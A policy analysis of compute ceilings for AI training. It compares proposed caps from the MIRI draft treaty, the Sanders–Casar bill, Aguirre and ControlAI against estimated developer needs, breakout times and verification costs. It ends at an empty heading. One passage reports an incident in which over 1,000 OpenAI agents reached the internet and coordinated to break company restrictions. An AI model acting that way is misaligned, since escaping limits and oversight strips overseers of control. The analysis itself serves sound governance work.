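Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 budget shows that final training runs can be a small part of the work. Reports based on documents for investors put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the figure to $2 billion, and added it to training, for a total of $5 billion in research and development.

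Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from roughly the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, allowing for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. For the others, it estimated FLOP and converted them into chip-hours. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the middle of the range for GPT-4o, would cost about $42 million at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour. Epoch AI's total for the final runs was around $500 million, or about 10% of the $5 billion.

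The accounting assumption has little effect on the result. If OpenAI had spread its research bill over three years, the total would have been $6 billion and the share about 8%. Without spreading, the share would have been about 12%. The investor documents are a bigger weakness, because they date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter.

Two Chinese developers have since provided a check. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of their released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Leaving out the Hailuo family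 lowers the share to about 12%, but that is probably too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo.

Companies spend this much on experiments partly to avoid wasting a large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a large run. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less experimentation, since they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

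All these shares are in dollars. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them usually buys fewer operations. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the money would account for about 18% of the operations, and one that took 22.6% would account for about 37%. A developer's yearly need in FLOP would then be roughly three to six times the sum of its final runs.

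### Separate baselines for a run and for a year

A per-run limit and an annual allowance need different baselines. For a per-run limit, the authority should measure the compute that licence holders ordinarily use for a final run, including post-training and anything else the counting rule covers. For an annual allowance, it should measure all the compute they use in a year of research and development.

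The invented developer uses between 8.0 and 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP for its counted run and 4.0 × 10^25 over the whole year. If an authority mistakenly used the per-run figure to set an annual allowance of 10^25, experiments alone would exhaust it long before the final run began. If it used the annual figure to set a per-run cap of 4.0 × 10^25, the developer could cancel its experiments and train a model with five times the compute of its usual one, on SB 53's count. An annual allowance that looks tight can still leave a lot of room for a single run unless a per-run limit accompanies it.

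Real frontier companies need far more for a year than any published run would suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. With steady growth, the average over 2025 was about 900,000. Roughly half of the company's compute that year went to research and development. At 40% utilisation, that half would have performed:

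450,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP

At 20% utilisation, the total would be about 2.8 × 10^27 operations. The spending figures give a total in the same range. At $2 an hour, $9 billion pays for 4.5 billion H100-hours, which at 25% utilisation perform about 4 × 10^27 operations. In 2025, OpenAI therefore needed roughly six to eleven times the compute of the largest published run, xAI's Grok 4.

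The other half of OpenAI's compute served users. An authority can leave that half out of an allowance for training and research, but has to count it when capping hardware. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI, with Anthropic at about 1.2 million. These totals include research, training and serving users, so an authority that treated them as training needs would overstate those needs, roughly doubling them in OpenAI's case.

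Yearly baselines also go out of date quickly. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Some of the increase pays for customers' use of the models, so research needs may be growing more slowly.

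### Whether compute predicts capability

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that training compute is too weak a guide to what a model can do. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her argument for policymakers. Removing duplicate or poor examples from the training data can improve a model without extra compute. So can fine-tuning, access to software tools, or prompting a model to reason step by step. New designs, such as the transformer on which current language models are based, have brought large advances that didn't always depend on more training compute. Cohere trains models and so has an interest in how regulators measure them, but researchers generally agree on much of this.

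The primer's examples of small models that beat much bigger ones are less convincing. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, for example, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. The numbers in those names are billions of parameters, and a small model that beats a large one may have had more training. In the Commission's set of eight models, one with 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much compute to train as one with 3.8 billion.

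Epoch AI's hidden-compute test suggests that test scores are related to training compute among similar models, because otherwise the estimates could hardly have come within a factor of 2.2 on average. But Epoch AI based the calculation on models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so the test is weak evidence about older or less efficient ones. Grok 4 is some evidence for Hooker's view. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

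Developers have put much more compute into the later stages of training since Hooker wrote, which has weakened one part of her case. In 2024 she could point to post-training methods that improved a model with almost no extra compute. Reinforcement learning can now use enough compute to noticeably raise a model's total. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI puts it at between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. As that share grows, counts that include reinforcement learning capture more of a model's improvement. Even a full count in FLOP understates how much hardware this stage takes, because chips achieve lower utilisation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, as Denain and Wu note.

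Her case has become stronger where models use compute after training. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 work through a problem at length before answering, and can do better when they work for longer. Training totals don't include this compute, but a hardware cap would limit how many long answers a developer can produce at once. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate these models' training compute, because the extra compute used in answering may have changed how scores relate to training compute.

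An authority can still measure need, but no single amount of compute corresponds to a given level of ability. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B took more than twelve times as much, though both are large open-weight language models from 2024 (anyone can download their parameters). If the authority took DeepSeek's run as typical and left little margin, developers with less efficient methods couldn't train a comparable model. If it took Llama's run as typical, a developer as efficient as DeepSeek would have more than twelve times the compute it needed for such a model and could use the excess to train a much more capable one.

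### Need by group

There is less evidence for the lower end of the range. The early entries in Epoch AI's compute records, from 2010, were university models trained with 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP, but current figures for university teams are scarce. The table therefore uses an illustrative run of 64 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The yearly figure for open-weight developers is based on the disclosed spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. That figure is probably somewhat high, since experiments use chips less efficiently.

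| Group | One training run (FLOP) | A year of research and development (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team | about 7 × 10^22 | no estimate | Illustration only |
| Specialised-model developer | about 10^23 for an image generator; just under 10^25 for Meta's video model Movie Gen | no estimate | European Commission and Epoch AI; two models |
| Open-weight developer | 10^23 for small models; 3 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 for large ones | about 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Published model details; spending from Denain and Wu |
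| Frontier company | 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 for models of 2025; no reliable figure for 2026 | about 3 to 6 × 10^27 | Epoch AI, partly from test scores; yearly figure for OpenAI in 2025 only |

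## Comparing proposed ceilings with current training

Proposals for hard limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the lowest limit, developers could not repeat runs that several companies completed in 2024, while the highest would allow every model with a public compute estimate.

The 10^24 figure is the prohibition threshold in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the treaty's threshold, according to the sponsors' section-by-section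 summary as reported in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026).

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, favours a much higher cap in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025). The limits usually attributed to him are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a system. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path*, wants tiered licences, and its briefs for legislators would require a training licence above 10^25 FLOP.

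The table gives each proposal's headroom ratio for a single training run by three of the groups in the table of needs above.

| Proposal | Line (FLOP) | Ratio for a university run | Ratio for a large open-weight model | Ratio for a frontier model of 2025 | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | 14 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.002 to 0.03 | Training prohibited |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | 140 | 0.25 to 3 | 0.02 to 0.3 | Development paused, then only with a charter |
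| ControlAI briefs | 10^25 | 140 | 0.25 to 3 | 0.02 to 0.3 | Training only with a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 14,000 | 25 to 330 | 2 to 33 | Training prohibited |

If the largest runs of mid-2026 followed the fivefold trend to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, even Aguirre's cap would be only 0.4 times that amount.

### What developers could no longer train

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, it would also need approval before releasing an advanced model and have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities. So 10^25 would be a cap during the pause and a licensing threshold afterwards.

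During the pause, no American developer could repeat the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, or of Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 or Grok-3.

Smaller projects could continue. OpenAI could train another gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using half the compute the bill allows. Meta's video model Movie Gen would fall just under the limit. University teams could use up to about 140 times the compute of the illustrative run.

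Training runs just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold are difficult to classify. The hypothetical developer whose run came to between 8.0 and 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the counting rule, might or might not be covered. A developer that trusts its estimate only to within 30% would have to plan for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or less to be sure of staying under the threshold. It would have good reason to be careful, because the penalties for trying to violate or circumvent the pause include up to 20 years in prison, and a company could also lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. An honest measurement error may not count as an attempt to break the law, but few developers would want to depend on a court's ruling.

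The bill's permanent ban depends on capability and has no compute figure. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before the bill's introduction, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity. The narrower wording makes the compute line more important, because a system that only equalled people at most tasks would probably escape the permanent ban, but its developer would still need a charter if it took 10^25 operations to train.

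A developer that stayed below 10^25 would still face the bill's other restrictions. Casar told reporters that the bill would also ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, models that try to escape human oversight, and "AI building AI", in which models develop their own successors.

The MIRI draft would forbid much more. Its commentary estimates that 50 to 100 existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They include DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B. Even Qwen3-8B, the largest of the small open models discussed earlier, took more compute to train than the draft would allow.

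People could keep using existing models, but developers could train them further only up to a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The hypothetical developer's reinforcement learning used sixteen times that much compute. The limit would therefore prevent developers from taking a large model built before the treaty and continuing to improve it, which a cap on new training runs alone would allow.

The ratio of 14 also overstates the university team's freedom under this treaty, because its illustrative run is about seven times the 10^22 FLOP above which training would need approval and monitoring. The team's 64 H100s would also have to be in a monitored facility, since the treaty would prohibit clusters faster than 16 H100s anywhere else. An unmonitored group running 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach the approval threshold in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the main prohibition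 at 10^24 FLOP.

Governments in the coalition would also restrict algorithmic research that moves towards superintelligence and work that could undermine verification. The only AI developers left alone would be those who keep their runs below 10^22 FLOP, use no more than 16 H100s and avoid the restricted topics.

### Limits that leave room for the models of 2025

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any training run with a public compute estimate. The largest, Grok 4's, used about half that amount. When he last revised the essay, Grok-3 was a month old and the cap was about 2.2 times its training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a developer starting from Grok-3's level would reach the cap in about six months.

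His way of counting would reduce the margin further. The appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts all computation that contributed to a model, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If an AI system produced some of the input, the computation behind that system counts too, and so on back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Distillation would therefore not lower a developer's total, whereas it does under the European Commission's rules.

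Suppose a developer trains each new model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly on text from the previous one, and no human significantly changes that text. By the fourth generation, the total is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds the cap even though each run was well below it. Developers would have an incentive to use human-written data, and inspectors would have to decide how much editing counts as a significant change.

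The speed limit covers the compute that models use after training. At 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, it would affect only very large deployments.

ControlAI's figure is a hundred times lower than Aguirre's, but developers could exceed it with permission. Applicants for a training licence would have to present risk-reduction plans that match the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. According to the British version of the brief, ControlAI would add a separate compute licence as the second of three tiers. *A Narrow Path* proposes that national regulators with some independence from politicians run the licensing system, with the power to halt training runs and permanently revoke licences.

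Under this scheme, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 if the regulator accepted its plans. A headroom ratio below 1 here means only that ordinary frontier developers would all need licences. Whether any of them could train would depend on what the regulator demanded, and if it refused every application, the 10^25 line would become a ban.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The proposals all aim to prevent superintelligence, or at least to prevent anyone from building it unsafely. They make different assumptions about how close the danger is, how long a fixed ceiling has to last, and how thoroughly governments could enforce it.

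MIRI's team argues that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and that setting the limit too high could have massive consequences, so it proposes starting with a low limit. It wants progress to stop before AI systems can automate AI research, which some independent experts' median predictions place between 2028 and 2033. The team also has little faith in inspecting larger models, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values. On that view, tests after training are a weak safeguard, and a prohibition is justified even if it means losing large benefits.

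Aguirre accepts more risk below his cap. In *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that hard limits on compute could probably prevent runaway superintelligence but might still permit some powerful and dangerous systems. His cap is a last barrier, so other rules would have to deal with those systems.

Sanders and Casar rely more on recent events. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites an incident in July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The incident is a good reason to worry about the newest models, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published. It is a much weaker reason to choose a ceiling of 10^25 over, say, 10^26. GPT-4's training compute was above 10^25, and people have been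 using it for more than three years.

Algorithmic efficiency could explain a gap of this size even between people who agreed about the danger. Suppose two planners both think that, with present methods, a dangerous capability appears at 10^27 FLOP, and that the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of three each year. After n years the capability appears at:

10^27 ÷ 3^n FLOP

The two planners disagree only about how often governments can agree on a new cap. The first expects to revise the cap every year and can set it at about 3 × 10^26. The second wants a cap that will last six years without revision, and so has to set it at about 1.4 × 10^24.

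The MIRI draft gives this drift as one reason for its low cap. The drafters expect that by the time any such treaty takes effect, better methods will make models trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable than those trained with the same compute today. If the compute needed for a given capability does fall threefold a year, a developer at the cap could match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months. The drafters envisage a halt that might last decades, and no fixed cap could stay effective that long, because a threefold annual improvement compounds to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. The treaty therefore also restricts research and allows its members to change the thresholds later.

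The American bill has the same problem over a shorter period. If the pause lasted two years, a run just under 10^25 FLOP could by the end match a run that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, more than Epoch AI lists for GPT-4.5. A ban on AI building AI might slow the improvement, but human researchers could presumably keep finding better methods with small runs.

The cost of enforcement, by contrast, is a reason to set higher caps. The table shows roughly how many H100s a developer would need to reach each cap in a year at 40% utilisation. The prices are based on the MIRI draft's estimate of $500,000 for 16 chips.

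| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 | 800 | $25 million |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | $2.5 billion |

Few organisations can buy 80,000 chips, and a building that holds them is hard to hide, but thousands of firms could afford 80. MIRI's team therefore has to ask for far more intrusive checks, including supply-chain tracking, monitoring of electricity use, challenge inspections and help from intelligence agencies. It argues that these checks are practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. This argument is persuasive for new chips, but inspectors would also have to find small clusters that companies bought before the treaty.

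Arms control is an obvious model for such checks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a worldwide moratorium, took principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Aguirre wants hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible, so that each country can be sure its rivals are complying. An 80,000-chip limit suits that purpose better than an 80-chip one, although a cheating country would be much closer to a dangerous system by the time it exceeded the higher limit.

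Specialists have no agreed method for settling these differences. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally thought thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what it should be. They widely agreed that training compute should not be the only test of whether a system poses unacceptable risks, and some warned that developers can game it. The proposals partly address these concerns by adding research restrictions, speed limits or bans on particular capabilities.

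### Lost research and competition with China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the American bill when its sponsors announced it on 3 September. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. It considers these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. It favours pursuing safety research alongside further development.

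The announcement contained no compute figure, so ITIF was objecting to a ban in principle, not to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. How much research would be lost depends on the ceiling and on whether the new department granted charters. At 10^25 FLOP, laboratories could probably go on training specialised scientific systems of the usual size, because Epoch AI's list of models at or above that level contains no biology models. They would have to do without new general-purpose models larger than GPT-4, which may be the more useful research assistants. American developers would lose some time if the department granted charters promptly, but if it never granted any, ITIF's description of a sweeping ban on future advances would be accurate.

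Casar responded to fears about existing products by saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The pause applies to development, but a company that sells an advanced system would later need a charter, so the promise holds only if the department grants one.

The sponsors answer the claim that the risks are speculative by pointing to the July incident and to the companies' own past promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said that they would stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, and Sanders's office accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself.

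ITIF's second objection is that China would continue and gain a decisive lead, leaving the underlying risks in place. MIRI's own estimate gives this argument considerable support. Its team thinks that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The American government could well need longer than that to staff a new department and write its rules. Even an agreement between the two countries would probably gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it worldwide.

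The sponsors reply that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Export controls could slow Chinese developers, but DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a third of the bill's limit, and its methods will improve. The bill would also start the American pause before any of those agreements existed. MIRI's draft avoids that weakness by making Chinese participation a condition of the whole scheme, but that makes it much harder to bring about.

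MIRI's team acknowledges that its treaty would also give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It considers these drawbacks acceptable because it sees even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. A reader who puts the chance far lower, or who trusts tests to catch a dangerous model in time, has little reason to accept a cap below the compute used to train models already in use.

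### Political prospects

In late September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had just been introduced in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass. The day before its introduction, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", although he seemed to be using the word for AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they win back both chambers in the November midterms. They would have to reintroduce it, because unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

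Less restrictive proposals are also before Congress. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models.

The MIRI treaty is further from adoption. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

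## Choosing the margin above typical need

Those proposals were mostly based on a level of compute that their drafters considered dangerous. A licensing authority can also start from the compute its licence holders typically use and multiply it by a headroom ratio. If they typically train with 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 2 puts the ceiling at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a ratio of 10 puts it at 10^26 FLOP.

### How long a margin lasts

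If the ceiling stays fixed while need keeps growing, the typical run reaches it after:

years = ln(headroom ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If typical needs grow fivefold a year, roughly the trend for frontier language models since 2020, a ratio of 2 lasts about 0.4 years, a ratio of 10 about 1.4 years and a ratio of 100 about 2.9 years. Each further factor of ten adds only another 1.4 years. To leave the ceiling unchanged for ten years, an authority would need a ratio of almost ten million, which would be no limit in practice. If licence holders' needs only double each year, a ratio of 10 lasts more than three years.

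Over the same period, better training methods let developers achieve more under a fixed ceiling. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a run at the ceiling achieves what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to about 2.1 years of better methods (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). Choosing a ceiling of 10^26 instead of 10^25 therefore brings any given capability forward by up to about two years, provided developers can afford to use the whole allowance.

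Algorithmic progress may also come in large jumps. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would achieve what previously took 1.4 × 10^26, and the tight ceiling would allow more capable models than the generous one did before the discovery.

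### The case for staying close to need

A ceiling with a ratio of 10 changes almost nothing on its first day, so it protects nobody if danger begins just above what developers have already built. MIRI's team favours a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. It adds that governments need to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would take more invasive checks. A ceiling that is too low is also easier to correct, since the authority can raise it the next year but cannot recall a model that thieves have copied.

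This is a good argument for a ceiling below the level of danger, wherever that is, but it supports a ceiling close to typical need only if the danger might start close to typical need. A developer of image generators that typically trains with 10^23 FLOP could have a ceiling ten times higher without exceeding 10^24, the prohibition line in MIRI's own draft. For a company that already trains with 5 × 10^26, the same ratio would allow 5 × 10^27, a scale about which there is no public evidence. So the argument for a small ratio is much stronger for frontier companies than for everyone else.

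There is also the matter of what developers can do to a model after its main training. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future improvements of this kind. They were discussing thresholds that trigger duties, but a cap needs the buffer at least as much. The buffer and the headroom then compete for the same space:

largest safe headroom ratio = (danger level ÷ typical need) ÷ safety buffer

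If typical need is 10^25 FLOP and danger starts at 10^27, a buffer of 10 puts the ceiling at 10^26 and leaves a headroom ratio of 10. If danger starts at 10^26 instead, the same buffer puts the ceiling at the danger level, and the ratio is 1.

Another worry is that developers will train right up to the ceiling. A published ceiling tells each company how far its rivals may lawfully go, and it may decide to get there first. There is little evidence for this. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so companies evidently don't always train at the largest scale available to them. But when a larger run is worthwhile, a ratio of 10 lets a developer scale up tenfold in one run, with no intermediate model for anyone to examine.

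How much that matters depends on how smoothly capabilities grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says performance rises with compute, but with "occasional surprising leaps". Heim and Koessler think some of these leaps come from how people measure performance. A model can get steadily closer to solving a mathematics problem while its score stays at zero, because the examiner accepts only the exact answer. That is limited reassurance when the harm is also all-or-nothing, as when an AI agent tries to break into a network.

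A limit on the size of each step would address most of this concern without lowering the ceiling. If no run could exceed three times the compute of the developer's largest tested model, going from 10^25 to 10^26 would take three runs, and inspectors could examine the two intermediate models.

### Spare hardware and breakout time

The best figures supporting a tight margin concern breakout time, which is how long a stock of chips takes to reach a given amount of training compute. For example, 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. Smaller stocks take proportionally longer.

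| H100s available | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A developer needs about 3,200 H100s to do a 10^25 FLOP training run in three months. If its licence allows only that many, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take two and a half years, but with ten times as many chips it would take three months. MIRI's draft would require countries to update the chip register every 90 days, which is about as long as the faster run would take. A register alone would be far too slow to catch such a run, so the draft also gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

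Breakout time can shrink even if the rules stay the same. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop capability research but keep adding hardware, with compute doubling every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes research on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the stronger country's frozen models. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

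More monitoring can make up for spare hardware, up to a point. In Gan's model, halving the time available for a response doubles the rate at which inspectors must be able to discover cheating, but neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With his example values, the agreement stops being workable in month 19, when the response time falls below 6.89 months. It would last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries could not sustain an agreement at all if monitoring cost twice as much.

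Gan offers these values as illustrations, and assumes that the stronger country would always need 12 months to gain a decisive lead by cheating. The direction of the result still seems sound, in that new chips keep reducing the warning time under a cap on training alone. Deterrence may also achieve little. In his model, at the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

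The main weakness of the breakout argument is that companies have a lot of hardware for purposes other than training. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served users. Spreading one run across all the company's sites would be hard, but a tenth of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. A tight limit on training runs would not lengthen that time. To do so, the authority would have to reduce the number of chips, which would leave fewer for customers, or reliably stop chips that serve customers from being used for training. MIRI's team cites an estimate that such controls, if built into the chips, need another two to five years of development.

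The team acknowledges that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone decommissioned their chips and factories. It chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using present models, and it relies on inspection and enforcement to address the risk. So even the plan with the lowest proposed ceiling leaves a great deal of spare hardware in place.

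### The case for leaving room

Training needs differ a lot even among developers with similar aims, so many runs exceed the typical one. A third illustration assumes that needs follow a lognormal distribution, in which they vary by multiples of the typical run, with a spread of half an order of magnitude. About two-thirds of runs then fall between a third of typical need and three times typical need. The share that a ceiling blocks is:

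share blocked = 1 − Φ(log10(headroom ratio) ÷ 0.5)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ceiling at 3 times typical need blocks about 17% of runs, and one at 10 times blocks about 2%. If needs grow fivefold a year and the ceiling stays fixed, these shares rise quickly.

| Headroom ratio at the start | Typical run reaches the ceiling after | Runs blocked at the start | After one year | After two years |
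|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 27% | 79% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.7 years | 17% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 2% | 27% | 79% |
| 100 | 2.9 years | almost none | 0.5% | 11% |

The assumed spread is a guess, but a plausible one, since Llama 3.1 405B took more than twelve times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. If the spread were a full order of magnitude, a ratio of 10 would block 16% of runs at the start, while with a quarter of an order, a ratio of 3 would block only 3%. An authority can reduce the spread by setting separate ceilings for different groups, such as video models and language models, each based on that group's typical need. Some blocked projects can also go ahead at a smaller scale. For example, a developer that wanted 4 × 10^25 FLOP but may use only 3 × 10^25 can train a somewhat smaller model.

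Errors in estimating typical need are a weaker reason for a high ceiling. If the authority uses developers' own records, and these are accurate to within 30%, a ceiling 1.3 times the estimated need is enough to keep a typical run legal.

Failed runs matter mainly under an annual allowance. A developer whose run fails after 60% of the work and who restarts from scratch uses 1.6 times the planned compute, and an annual allowance would have to cover both attempts. A per-run limit would not need to rise if the authority left abandoned runs out of the count, as the European Commission does. If the authority bases the annual allowance on what developers actually use in a year, that figure already includes the usual failures, so the margin only has to cover an unusually bad year.

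A tight ceiling could protect companies that gained their expertise before it existed from newcomers. Barnett's catalogue of training methods suggests that newcomers could still discover many methods under such a ceiling. About half of his 36 innovations would have been possible with just eight H100s, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But he counted only published experiments, which leaves out the failures that preceded them and much of the later work needed to show that a method works at larger scale. The compute used to develop an innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

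Newcomers therefore need a lot of compute in total, but they can use most of it in small experiments. They have a strong case for a generous annual allowance but a weaker one for a high limit per run.

Barnett's results also count against tight ceilings. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he thinks scarcity could push researchers towards methods that need less compute, which would weaken a FLOP ceiling. If a tight cap raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to fourfold, then after two years a run at the ceiling would match one that originally needed sixteen times as much compute, instead of nine. Nobody has measured whether this would happen, and researchers with less compute for experiments might just as easily make slower progress.

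A ceiling that blocks ordinary work may lose the support it needs. Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal, and a ban on the run is the strictest requirement possible. Gan's model can be used to test what happens if a cap reduces the benefits of cooperating. In his example, each country gets 2.5 units of value from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating without a response. Suppose a tighter cap took 0.3 units of benefit from each cooperating country without reducing the danger any further. Both countries would have less reason to pay for monitoring and more reason to cheat. With 2.2 in place of 2.5 in his formulas, the agreement would need a response time of 13.6 months. Only 12 are available at the start, so it would fail immediately.

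A tighter cap might also make cooperation safer, and a large enough gain would reverse the result. States have accepted limits below existing levels before. MIRI's team points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships. Those ships belonged to governments, but a ceiling below ordinary need would fall on companies and their customers, who can lobby against it every year.

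### Whether harm climbs or jumps

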